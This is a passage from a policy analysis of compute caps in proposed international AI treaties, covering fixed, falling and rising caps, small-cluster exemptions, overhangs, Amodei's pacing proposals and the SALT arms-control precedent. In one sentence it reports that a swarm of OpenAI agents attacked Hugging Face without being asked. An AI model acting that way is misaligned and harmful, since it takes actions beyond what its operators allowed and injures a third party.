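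### The costs of restricting research

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it necessary here. They hope the restrictions will do little harm outside AI, but expect they may have to be fairly broad within it. Because it is hard to foresee where research will lead, officials would sometimes forbid harmless work or approve work that later proved dangerous.

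Some of the proposed checks would be intrusive. Scher discusses software to monitor researchers' computers, review of papers before publication, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. US law already treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody creates it, but the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

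The draft replies that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a private company that controlled a superintelligence could gain unrivalled power. The strength of this reply depends on how likely the reader thinks superintelligence is in the near future, and a reader who thinks it very unlikely has little reason to accept these controls.

### If AI systems do the research

The research ban relies on human researchers being few and afraid of prison. AI systems are easy to copy and might not fear punishment. Scher expects that by the time an agreement took effect, AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. A secret project would then need only chips and a sufficiently capable model.

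It would not need many chips, either. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Automated filters could look for forbidden research in the prompts and outputs of AI systems, and monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But the filters would work only on chips that inspectors had already found, so to be confident that nobody was breaking the ban, inspectors would need to cover virtually every cluster able to run such a model.

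This undermines an assumption behind the draft, which would let people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Barnett classes a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a catastrophically harmful one, and says governments would have to monitor its use. If Scher's forecast is right, some models would fit this description before the treaty took effect. A fixed training cap and a ban on human research would then be insufficient even by the reasoning of the draft's supporters. The parties would also have to control the use of existing models, including on small clusters, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

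### Higher fixed caps

Other proposals set the cap much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify limits: the MIRI draft, Aguirre's essay, Miotti's proposal and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Proposal | Training cap (FLOP) | Reporting threshold (FLOP) | Computing speed prohibited above (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | None stated |
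| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None stated | None stated |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ |

The highest cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, is 1,000 times the lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP. If methods improve tenfold a year, the highest cap permits today what the lowest cap without research restrictions would permit in three years.

Aguirre accepts that his limits might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. He aims more narrowly to prevent runaway superintelligence. He adds a limit on how fast an AI system may compute while in use, which he puts at 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Better training methods would not loosen this second limit directly, although a more efficient model could do more within it.

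His counting rules also address distillation, which is one way around a training cap. Under *Keep the Future Human*, the total for a distilled model includes the computation used to train the larger model it learned from. If the larger model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the smaller one counts as having taken more than that, however little computation its own training needed. Computation used to prepare data for fine-tuning counts as well. The rules therefore count as computation some savings that other estimates would attribute to better methods. They do not account for savings from a more efficient model design or a better selection of human writing. They also exclude failed trials that developers discard, so the cap would leave the search for better methods largely unrestricted.

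Aguirre's example begins with the US government asking companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It would urge other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift the pause if they refused. The cap would therefore depend on what other governments do, but not on algorithmic progress. The MIRI draft, by contrast, allows its numbers to change, and Barnett, who builds on it, concludes that governments must lower the cap if it becomes possible to train dangerous models below it.

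## Lowering the cap as training becomes more efficient

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a falling cap three years before Barnett. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a TIME article, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that the six-month pause in AI development proposed in a public letter that year was far too short. He wanted governments to stop large training runs everywhere and indefinitely. They would cap the computing power that anyone, including governments and militaries, could use for training, and lower the cap over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. In the notation used earlier, C would fall as fast as A rises, so that E stays constant. Yudkowsky did not specify the initial cap or how fast it should fall.

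### What the treaty drafts require

Andrea Miotti turned the idea into treaty articles later that year. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* starts with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and regulates training above 10²¹. Miotti writes in the summary that both numbers "will need to be lowered over time", but no article obliges the parties to lower the cap or contains a rate or formula for doing so. The parties must only meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it, and they recognize that dangerous AI will take less computation as methods improve. If a review conference ended without a decision, the cap would presumably stay where it was. The treaty also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence at any amount of computation, so an outdated cap would not make them lawful. But to enforce that ban, inspectors would have to judge capability, which the limit on FLOP was meant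 to avoid.

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) proposes that an international research consortium update the cap, and that only this consortium be allowed to train models above it. A cap that permits too much could let someone outside the consortium build human-level AI, while one that permits too little would delay some safe work. (Miotti's text seems to have "too low" and "too high" the wrong way round here.) He also suggests wording for governments to adopt that promises to revise the limit as technology advances, which they could do by raising it. The cap of 10²⁷ FLOP that *How to Catch a GPU* lists under Miotti's name is a thousand times the cap in either of these 2023 texts.

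Barnett would lower the cap for a narrower reason, because dangerous models may become possible below it. He argues that a training limit works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and the models people can train below the limit are not dangerous. Yudkowsky would lower the cap for every gain in efficiency. By Barnett's reasoning, governments could leave the cap alone as long as some margin of safety remained, but he doubts they would know how much remained. He therefore advises them to act early instead of waiting for a clear signal.

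### Three ways to decide the size of a cut

None of these proposals specifies how far the cap should fall in a given year. The parties could agree on a schedule when they sign, lower the cap to match measured gains in efficiency, or wait to lower it until a model trained below the cap shows a dangerous capability.

A preset schedule requires a forecast of how quickly training will become more efficient. If the parties divide the cap by d each year while methods become r times as efficient, permitted effective compute changes by a factor of r/d each year. Suppose they set d to match an expected threefold annual improvement, but methods improve tenfold. After three years, developers could lawfully use 37 times as much effective compute as the original cap allowed. If the parties expect tenfold progress and get threefold, permitted effective compute falls to a thirty-seventh of its starting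 value over the same period, and the treaty prohibits much training that they considered safe. Errors of this size are quite likely, because Ho's 80% interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year. A schedule also doesn't account for sudden gains. Its advantages are that everybody knows next year's cap in advance and nobody has to examine a training method to calculate it.

Regulators who measure efficiency gains as they happen don't have to forecast them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to describing how this would work. An expert panel would follow a broad set of capability tests and adjust the cap when a model reached a given level of performance with less computation than any earlier model. The paper opposes using the tests to decide whether a model may be trained, because they can miss dangers that nobody has thought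 of, but considers them good enough for tracking how much computation a known level of performance takes. It leaves open which tests to use and calls for a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

How far the cap falls depends heavily on the choice of tests. With the loss-based estimate of threefold progress a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10²² after three years. With the median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, it would fall to about 2.4 × 10²⁰, roughly 150 times lower. A panel could average the two rates, but it would have no principled way to weight them.

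The panel's adjustments would also always be late, since somebody has to train a more efficient model before anyone can measure it. If methods improve tenfold a year and the cap follows six months behind, permitted effective compute is about 3.2 times what the parties intended, or ten times with a one-year delay. The parties could set the cap lower from the start to compensate, but they would need a forecast to decide how much lower. Developers would have reason to lengthen the delay, because each efficient model they disclosed would reduce what they could train the next year. They might hold back their best methods or deliberately waste computation in the runs that the panel watched.

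The cap could be lowered only when inspectors find a dangerous model trained below it, meaning one with a capability on an agreed list, such as being able to help substantially with AI research. This option interferes least with harmless training, but it requires a reliable test for danger, which does not exist. Barnett notes that researchers struggle to translate benchmark results into a level of risk, and that benchmarks often miss important abilities. The typical error is to lower the cap too late, after a dangerous model already exists.

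The cut would also have to be large. Suppose inspectors find that a dangerous model took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If methods were improving tenfold a year, a new cap just below that figure would be useless within weeks. To prevent similar models from being trained legally for two years, the parties would have to cut the cap a further hundredfold, to 3 × 10²¹. They could reduce the problem by lowering the cap when a milder capability appears, one that normally comes well before the dangerous one. Barnett similarly says that governments need to know about AI systems that can automate research before anyone builds them. But the order in which capabilities appear is also uncertain, and a very cautious trigger would work much like cutting the cap for every measured gain in efficiency.

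### The 16-chip floor

All of these designs eventually meet the same practical limit, because they depend on undeclared clusters being too slow to carry out a forbidden run. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of 16 processors undeclared. It assumes that the chips work in an 8-bit number format at half their maximum speed, which is realistic but optimistic. Each chip then performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 16 of them perform about 1.37 × 10²¹ a day. Such a cluster would need about 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 7.3 days to reach 10²². The table shows how long it would need to reach a cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls each year.

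| Years after the start | Cap cut threefold each year (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Cap cut tenfold each year (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 730 days | 10²⁴ | 730 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 243 days | 10²³ | 73 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 10²² | 7 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 10²¹ | 18 hours |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 10²⁰ | 2 hours |

The cap becomes unenforceable gradually. Few people would run a secret project for two years on hardware that is losing value, but three months is an ordinary length for a training run. With threefold cuts, the cap enters the range between these two durations towards the end of the second year, and with tenfold cuts before the end of the first. At 10²² FLOP, the cap also meets the level at which the draft begins to require reports. Unless the parties had lowered the reporting level too, there would then be no monitored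 band between the two levels to provide early warning.

A fixed cap would not avoid the problem, because better methods make small clusters more useful whatever limit the treaty sets, and training runs on those clusters would remain legal. A falling cap would eventually prohibit these runs, but inspectors would have no declared facility to visit and little chance of detecting them.

To keep undeclared clusters two years away from a forbidden run, the parties would have to shrink the exemption as fast as they cut the cap. If they cut both threefold each year, the exemption would fall to five chips after one year, fewer than two after two, and less than one after three. Scher and his co-authors note that the size of cluster governments would have to monitor would also shrink threefold each year. They expect it to eventually reach ordinary consumer computers, which inspectors may be unable to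 monitor and which they think inspectors should not monitor.

Even so, they think the limit might have to drop from 16 processors to eight. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have also suggested a limit of about eight, in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They reason that a limit set too low hampers a few people who can afford $270,000 worth of processors, while a limit set too high could kill everyone. That is a strong reason to choose eight over 16 if one accepts the premise, but halving the limit offsets only seven or eight months of progress if training becomes three times as efficient each year, or less than four months if it becomes ten times as efficient.

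Small clusters can also be combined. Ten exempt clusters working together without loss of efficiency would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days. The MIRI draft treats chips networked to share a workload as a single cluster, so this would be illegal, but enforcement would depend on detecting it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of undeclared clusters or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic that such training produces. He concedes that competent adversaries might evade the internet checks, and that lowering the size limit would make tracking harder and more intrusive. As the limit fell, a treaty that began with inspections of large data centres would come to involve small companies, university departments and eventually private homes.

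### Objections to a falling cap

One complaint is that a falling cap prohibits training that was legal the year before. If the cut exactly matches progress, developers can still train an equally good model with fewer operations. The loss falls on fields where progress is slower than on the tests the treaty body uses. After three annual threefold cuts, a research group whose methods had not improved would have a twenty-seventh of the effective compute it started with. Miotti answers that the vast majority of AI development takes far less than 10²⁴ FLOP, but this becomes less reassuring as the cap approaches 10²². Exemptions are a better answer. Those in the MIRI draft also cover safety evaluations, and some exempt runs may exceed the cap under supervision. Yudkowsky would have considered a single exemption, for models trained only on biology, and would have dropped it if it complicated matters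 at all. Every exemption gives developers something to argue about, but without any, a cap that fell for years would do much more damage to harmless work.

Investors would lose money too. Barnett observes that companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep advancing, which makes restraint more costly the longer governments wait. Most of that loss would come when the treaty first imposed a cap, since a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP already makes the largest clusters pointless for training. Later cuts would affect those who bought hardware to suit the cap. A cluster of 100 H100s takes 117 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. After three annual threefold cuts, it would complete the largest permitted run in just over four days. The owner could still do more runs or use the chips to operate existing models, so the hardware would keep some value. A preset schedule would let buyers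 plan for the cuts, whereas a triggered cut could come without notice.

A harder problem is that measuring efficiency could spread the methods that improve it. Inspectors can count chips without learning what runs on them, whereas rules about algorithms are much more complicated to apply, as the essay *Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance* points out. A cap tied to measured efficiency gives up part of this advantage, because a panel has to look at the code and data to learn why a model took less computation. In the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every monitored run, and developers would have to disclose all their training code and data. Inspectors would not be allowed to take storage devices out of the building, but they could remember a method and bring it home to a rival country, where it might be used in a hidden cluster.

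The treaty body could limit this by recording only how much computation a run used and how well the model scored, without publishing the method. But it would then struggle to distinguish a real advance from a model tuned to the tests or distilled from a larger one. If the cap suddenly fell fivefold, the announcement alone would tell every researcher that somebody had found a method about five times as efficient, which a cut on a preset schedule would not. The MIRI draft would carry much of this risk of disclosure anyway, because its whitelist already requires inspectors to read the code.

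Lowering the cap also does not remove models that developers have already trained. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. The weights (parameters) of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and training normally leaves copies on many chips. A government that deleted every copy might be unable to convince its rivals that it had. Miotti's treaty prohibits possessing or using systems above the cap, so lowering it would apparently also make existing models above the new level illegal. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, so the parties would also have to lower its separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. Otherwise, with threefold annual cuts, the main cap would fall to that level after about two years, and from then on developers could use more computation to improve an old model than to train a new one.

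A late cut is therefore worth much less than an early one. If the cap is too high for even one year, the models trained that year remain available after it is lowered. This weighs most heavily against waiting for a dangerous capability to appear before lowering the cap, and it is also a reason to start with a low cap.

Finally, a falling cap increases the jump that would follow if the treaty ended. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay broadly in favour of being able to restrain AI, warns of such "overhangs", in which unused progress accumulates and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it. After three years of annual threefold cuts, returning to the original cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would increase permitted effective compute 27-fold at once. Under a fixed cap, the same gain would have arrived gradually. The parties could lift the cap in stages, but not if the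 treaty collapsed. How much this matters depends on the danger. Gradual exposure helps a society adjust to job losses or better cyberattacks, but it is of little use against a superintelligence that nobody can control. People who fear that outcome would rather risk a sudden jump later than permit steady progress towards it.

### How much time lowering buys

Lowering the cap can keep lawful, monitored training at a constant level of capability, but it can't stop undeclared clusters from reaching that level. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, which takes 4.2 years at the threefold rate or two at the tenfold rate, 16 chips could reach it in a week. A treaty that held capability at the level of 10²⁷ FLOP would have five years at the tenfold rate before 16 chips could reach that level in a week, but only because it permitted a thousand times as much effective compute from the first day.

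Yudkowsky's position has changed accordingly. He and Soares now write that AI's need for enormous computing power "won't last forever", and they want a ban on research as well. Another page on their site, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, deals separately with better chips, longer training runs on more chips, and better algorithms, because all three have contributed to progress.

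Slower research would make a falling cap much easier to sustain. If restrictions held growth in training efficiency to a factor of 1.26 a year, the illustrative rate for a tenth of today's research effort, the parties would need to lower the cap by only about 21% each year. The exemption for small clusters could shrink at the same rate, from 16 chips to about five over the first five years.

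## Raising the cap on a schedule or by condition

A government that prefers a rising cap accepts that better models will come, but wants enough time between them for people to study each one and prepare for the next. The parties to a treaty could schedule the increases in advance, make each increase depend on safety conditions, or tie the cap to the largest model in existence.

### A preset growth limit

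OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the most advanced developers might eventually agree to limit how fast the computation used for new models grows, but it gave no rate. A treaty could limit this growth by listing the cap for each of the next ten years in an annex.

Suppose that without a treaty, developers would increase training computation fivefold each year while methods became three times as efficient. The effective compute of the largest run would then grow 15-fold a year. If a treaty lets the cap double each year and methods improve at the same rate as before, permitted effective compute grows 6-fold a year. After three years it has grown 216-fold, compared with 3,375-fold without the treaty. Developers without a treaty would have reached 216-fold growth after about two years, so three years of the treaty delay that level by only about one year.

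The effect of a growth limit depends heavily on how fast methods improve. The table shows how many years effective compute takes to grow 100-fold at three rates of efficiency gain. The lowest, 1.26, is the illustrative rate for a world that has cut AI research to a tenth of its present level.

| Efficiency gain per year | No treaty, training computation grows 5-fold a year | Cap doubles each year | Fixed cap |
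|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 20 years |
| 3 | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |

If methods improve tenfold a year, the three policies differ by less than a year in how long they last. If most research is suppressed, a fixed cap lasts four times as long as one that doubles. The choice of schedule therefore matters most to governments that can also restrict research.

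Raising a cap on training FLOP makes sense only if the parties want faster progress than better methods already provide under a fixed cap. If they want effective compute to grow by a factor of g each year and methods become r times as efficient, they must multiply the cap by g/r each year. For effective compute to double annually while efficiency triples, they would have to cut the cap by a third each year. If efficiency grew tenfold, they would have to cut it by 80%.

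The starting level also matters. A cap that began at 10²⁴ FLOP and doubled each year would take ten years to reach 10²⁷, the fixed cap that Aguirre proposes. But if efficiency also tripled each year, developers under the rising cap could match the results of a first-year run of 10²⁷ FLOP in just under four years.

Like any preset schedule, this one would let companies plan their hardware purchases, and the promise of larger runs later would give them a reason to tolerate the treaty. But the cap would rise even if safety research had stalled. Negotiators would be guessing how quickly researchers and institutions could adapt, and they have even less evidence about that than about training efficiency. If they guessed wrong, someone would have to win agreement to stop an increase the treaty had already promised.

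### The overhang argument

A fixed cap can create an overhang, as a falling one does, if companies keep making and installing chips while it is in force. When the parties lift the cap or the treaty collapses, a developer can immediately train a model far larger than any that people have had time to study. If the cap had risen each year, developers would have started using the same computing power in smaller steps.

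The jump when a cap ends is H/C, where H is the largest run that a developer could complete with the available chips and C is the cap just before it was lifted. Under a fixed cap without research restrictions, better methods do not add to the jump, because developers have been using them all along. If the treaty also froze methods, developers could start using the forbidden ones when it ended, which would add to the jump if anyone had developed them in secret or could do so quickly.

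Suppose H and C are equal when the treaty begins, and the available hardware doubles every year. After five years, lifting a fixed cap would permit a run 32 times as large, while lifting a cap that had doubled each year would permit no increase. If hardware grew fivefold a year instead, lifting the fixed cap would permit a 3,125-fold increase, and lifting the doubling cap would still permit one of about 98-fold. Gradual increases prevent an overhang only if the cap rises as fast as the hardware, in which case it barely restrains anyone.

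Some of the gap between the cap and what developers are able to train can exist from the first day. If leading developers could already carry out runs of 10²⁶ FLOP when a cap of 10²⁴ took effect, lifting it a week later would permit a hundredfold jump in training compute without any new chips. A lower starting cap gives a larger safety margin but also creates a larger overhang.

Chips would not necessarily accumulate. A training cap removes one reason to buy them, but companies would still need chips to run existing models for customers, and many of those chips can also train models. With no other rule, production would probably continue, though more slowly than if companies expected ever larger training runs. The MIRI draft allows the parties to limit annual production partly for this reason. Chips also wear out and become obsolete. Suppose output has been doubling each year, the parties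 freeze it at its current level, and chips last five years. The world's stock would then level off at about 2.6 times its size at the freeze. A production limit would therefore keep the overhang from growing indefinitely, but would not remove it.

A developer also could not use the whole stock overnight. Chips that serve customers are spread across many data centres, and a single large run needs them in one place or linked by very fast connections. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy a cluster of 100,000 H100s for months, and a cluster that size is easy to find. Governments would therefore have some time to react, although they might be unable to agree on how to do so after a treaty had collapsed.

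The overhang argument applies mainly if the treaty ends in a disorderly way, such as through a war, a withdrawal or a change of government in a major country, because in an orderly end the parties can lift a fixed cap in stages. Its strength therefore depends on how likely a disorderly end is under each kind of cap. A rising cap might last longer because companies would have less to gain from breaking it, or it might break sooner because each increase would bring the parties closer to models valuable enough to be worth a breach.

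Besides giving society time to adjust, gradual increases give safety researchers more capable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people, carry out cyberattacks or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment (whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a cap imposed too early wastes some of researchers' time, because they learn less from weaker models. But he also considers current models an almost endless source of insight, and thinks that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the danger. The MIRI draft would let people keep using such models under a fixed cap. Researchers would need the cap to rise only after they had learned most of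 what they could from existing models, or if the next generation failed in ways that this one does not.

### Increases that depend on safety conditions

Under a conditional increase, the cap would stay where it is until researchers had shown that larger training runs were safe. Supporters of fixed and falling caps already have something like this in mind. To make it a treaty rule, negotiators would have to define sufficient evidence of safety and decide how many additional FLOP that evidence would allow.

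In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) describes the wording as careful and slightly vague. The signatories proposed no schedule for training computation, and could hardly have defended one, since they say the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace.

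Amodei's essay followed in September. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that their governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. His summary of the plan gives no FLOP figure or permitted rate of growth.

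Amodei (2026) was more specific in November, when he set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Two of them would work as conditions on further progress. Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Common Dreams, in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), describes these as thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further. A company would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. In both outlets' accounts of the five principles, the limits depend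 on time and safety, not FLOP.

A training cap and a waiting period would complement each other, because the cap limits the size of each run and the waiting period limits how often models can improve. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of models triples effective compute and takes two months to develop with the help of the one before. Six generations a year would multiply effective compute 729-fold. With a 90-day wait after each generation, a company would complete two or three a year, for a gain of 9- to 27-fold. But if each generation brought a tenfold gain, the wait alone would still permit 100- to 1,000-fold growth. In practice, the wait would also slow development less, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

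A training cap and a waiting period need different kinds of inspection. An inspector can check a training total from the number of chips and how long they ran. To check a waiting period, someone has to know what thousands of copies of a model are doing inside a company and judge whether a new model is capable enough to trigger the rule. Amodei relies on the embedded evaluators for this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Rival governments would probably be much slower to admit such evaluators than to let inspectors count chips.

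Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The company plans to wait longer if the improvements are insufficient, and small-scale research continues meanwhile. It is also testing a 14-day wait before using a new leading model in research to make its successor more capable. During that wait, it may use the model for safety and security work if it judges internal use safe. Anthropic sets these conditions and decides whether it has met them, whereas in a treaty, rivals would have to accept the decision.

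Some conditions would be easier to judge than others. Inspectors can check whether a developer has secured its model weights, but they cannot easily establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Findings about existing models may also be weak evidence about larger ones. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, warns that abilities can appear in unpredictable jumps, and it proposes approving models one at a time. Before a large training run, a developer would give the regulator a timeline, estimates of how the model's capabilities would progress and proof of agreed safety measures. The regulator would set further requirements during training, and the developer would have to show by experiment that the model met them before release. A treaty could use the same procedure for individual runs above its cap. Each approval would then cover a single run, whereas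 raising the cap would permit larger runs by every developer.

If the parties raised the cap for everyone, they would have to choose the size of each step. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP takes three tenfold steps or seven of about threefold. With six months of study after each step, three steps would take a year and a half and seven would take three and a half years. Smaller steps make it more likely that a dangerous ability first appears in a weak form that people can handle, but they also give companies more chances to lobby officials for a favourable decision.

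Any such finding would go out of date as training methods improved. Suppose inspectors conclude that runs of 10²⁵ FLOP are safe with this year's methods. If efficiency triples each year, then in just over two years a run of that size will be equivalent to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with this year's methods, which nobody will have approved. The parties would have to repeat the tests, restrict the methods or lower the cap again. A conditional cap that could only rise would gradually permit models that nobody had examined.

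Nobody knows how long it would take to meet a demanding condition. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop, thinks that making the risks very small would require a slowdown of many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he rejects the idea that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He argues that the United States could not slow down that long alone, because its lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If Lifland is right, a strict condition would keep the cap fixed for years while the overhang grew. If the parties relaxed the condition to avoid this, they would again be raising the cap on a schedule.

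### Caps that follow the largest model

Heim and Koessler mention a reporting threshold that moves automatically with the largest model, but they do not develop the idea into a proposal. They would still let officials correct the threshold as knowledge improved.

Such a threshold would let regulators choose which models to watch. A threshold above the frontier covers only the next, unfamiliar models. One at the frontier also covers the best existing models, and one below it adds a margin of safety but also covers many models that may prove harmless. Heim and Koessler read the EU's AI Act as targeting the moving frontier, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. On that reading, the Act's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP would need to rise as developers trained larger models.

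A cap tied to the largest training run would have to be a multiple of that run, such as twice its size, or no lawful run could ever raise it. Each developer who trained at the cap would then double it for everyone. If such a run took three months, the cap could rise 16-fold in a year. To slow this, the treaty would have to limit how often the cap could rise. A limit of one doubling a year would amount to a preset schedule that advanced only when somebody used the full allowance.

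The rule would also raise the cap whenever a member cheated or a country outside the treaty trained a larger model. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and a country outside the treaty trains a model with 10²⁷. A cap defined as twice the largest run would jump to 2 × 10²⁷, and every member could then train models that large. Some governments might want this so that they don't fall behind, but the least cautious country would then set the limit for all the others. The parties could prevent this by counting only lawful runs by members, but then the cap would no longer track the frontier.

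### Why arguments for raising reporting thresholds fit a cap poorly

One argument for raising a reporting threshold is that a fixed one places a growing burden on regulators and smaller developers. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that regulators who raise a threshold only to save costs accept more risk to society.

They consider new knowledge a better reason to raise a threshold. If a regulator sets a low threshold out of caution, and tests then show that the models covered pose little risk, the regulator should raise it and concentrate on models that might be dangerous. They therefore expect precautionary thresholds to rise over time.

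The licensing scheme in *Certified Safe* depends on the number of covered models staying small, which the high cost of training was supposed to ensure. The largest training investment grew from $600,000 in 2017 to over $100 million in 2024, doubling about every nine months, and on that trend a single model would cost a billion dollars by 2027. But the cost of a fixed number of FLOP falls even as the largest runs become more expensive. The $100 million models of 2024 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's figure of about a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 implies about $100 million for 10²⁶, the reporting threshold in President Biden's order. These rough figures may not count the same costs, but they suggest that the price of crossing the threshold had begun to fall, though it was still far more than most firms could pay. By then, President Trump had already revoked the order.

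The argument from new knowledge is the most relevant to a cap, but a cap makes that knowledge harder to get. Regulators can learn by testing models above a reporting threshold because developers are still allowed to train them. A cap prohibits that training, so the evidence has to come from models that predate the treaty, supervised exceptions or a body like the consortium Miotti proposes.

The argument for raising a cap to reduce burden applies mainly to inspectors. As computation becomes cheaper, more firms can afford to exceed the cap, so inspectors have more potential violators to watch. A higher cap would help them because a forbidden run would again need a conspicuously large cluster. But raising the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP would also allow each run to be a thousand times larger.

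## SALT II and its allowance of one new missile type

The 1972 freeze on missile launchers had the same weakness as a fixed training cap, because American and Soviet engineers kept increasing what each launcher could deliver. In SALT II, seven years later, negotiators tried to correct this by also limiting changes to the missiles themselves.

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. Both countries also kept ballistic missiles on submarines. A launcher holds and fires the missile, and was usually an underground silo or a tube in a submarine's hull. The missile's rocket stages burn in turn and drop away, and the remaining part releases one or more re-entry vehicles, each of which carries a nuclear warhead to its target. Negotiators counted re-entry vehicles, which is equivalent to counting warheads. Some missiles carry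 multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), each of which can be aimed at a different target.

### The 1972 freeze

SALT I included an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons, which the State Department described to President Nixon as limited in scope and time. For five years, neither country could start building additional fixed ICBM launchers. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) gives the starting totals as about 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. The Soviet Union could increase its submarine launchers to 950, but above 740 it had to dismantle an older launcher for each one it added. Both countries could put better missiles in their existing launchers.

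This suited the United States, which had not increased its number of strategic missiles since 1967, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. It was fitting its existing missiles with MIRVs, which gave it a lead in warheads even though the Soviet Union had overtaken it in ICBMs. The Soviet Union then began fitting MIRVs too. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* includes the treaty's text and the figures that the two governments exchanged for SALT II.

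| Launchers | US, Nov. 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, Nov. 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM, total | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| ICBM, with MIRVs | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| Submarine, total | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| Submarine, with MIRVs | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |

The totals had stayed within the freeze. The American numbers were the same as in 1967, and the Soviet Union had about 220 fewer ICBM launchers than in 1972 because it had been replacing old ones with submarine launchers. But in the seven and a half months between the two dates, the Soviet Union equipped another 48 launchers with MIRVs without changing either total.

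These figures also allow a rough count of warheads. The United States declared that it had put no more than three on any Minuteman III, its only ICBM with MIRVs. If all 550 carried three and the other ICBMs carried one, the 1,054 U.S. launchers held about 2,150 warheads. Some of the additional warheads came before the freeze. The three Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs, the SS-17, SS-19 and SS-18, had flown with up to four, six and ten warheads respectively. If those missiles carried full loads and the rest carried one warhead each, the 1,398 Soviet launchers held between about 3,200 and 5,700, depending on the mix of missiles. Edward Rowny, an opponent of SALT II, recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that the Soviet Union had about 6,000 ICBM warheads and the United States had 2,000, though he is probably describing a slightly later date.

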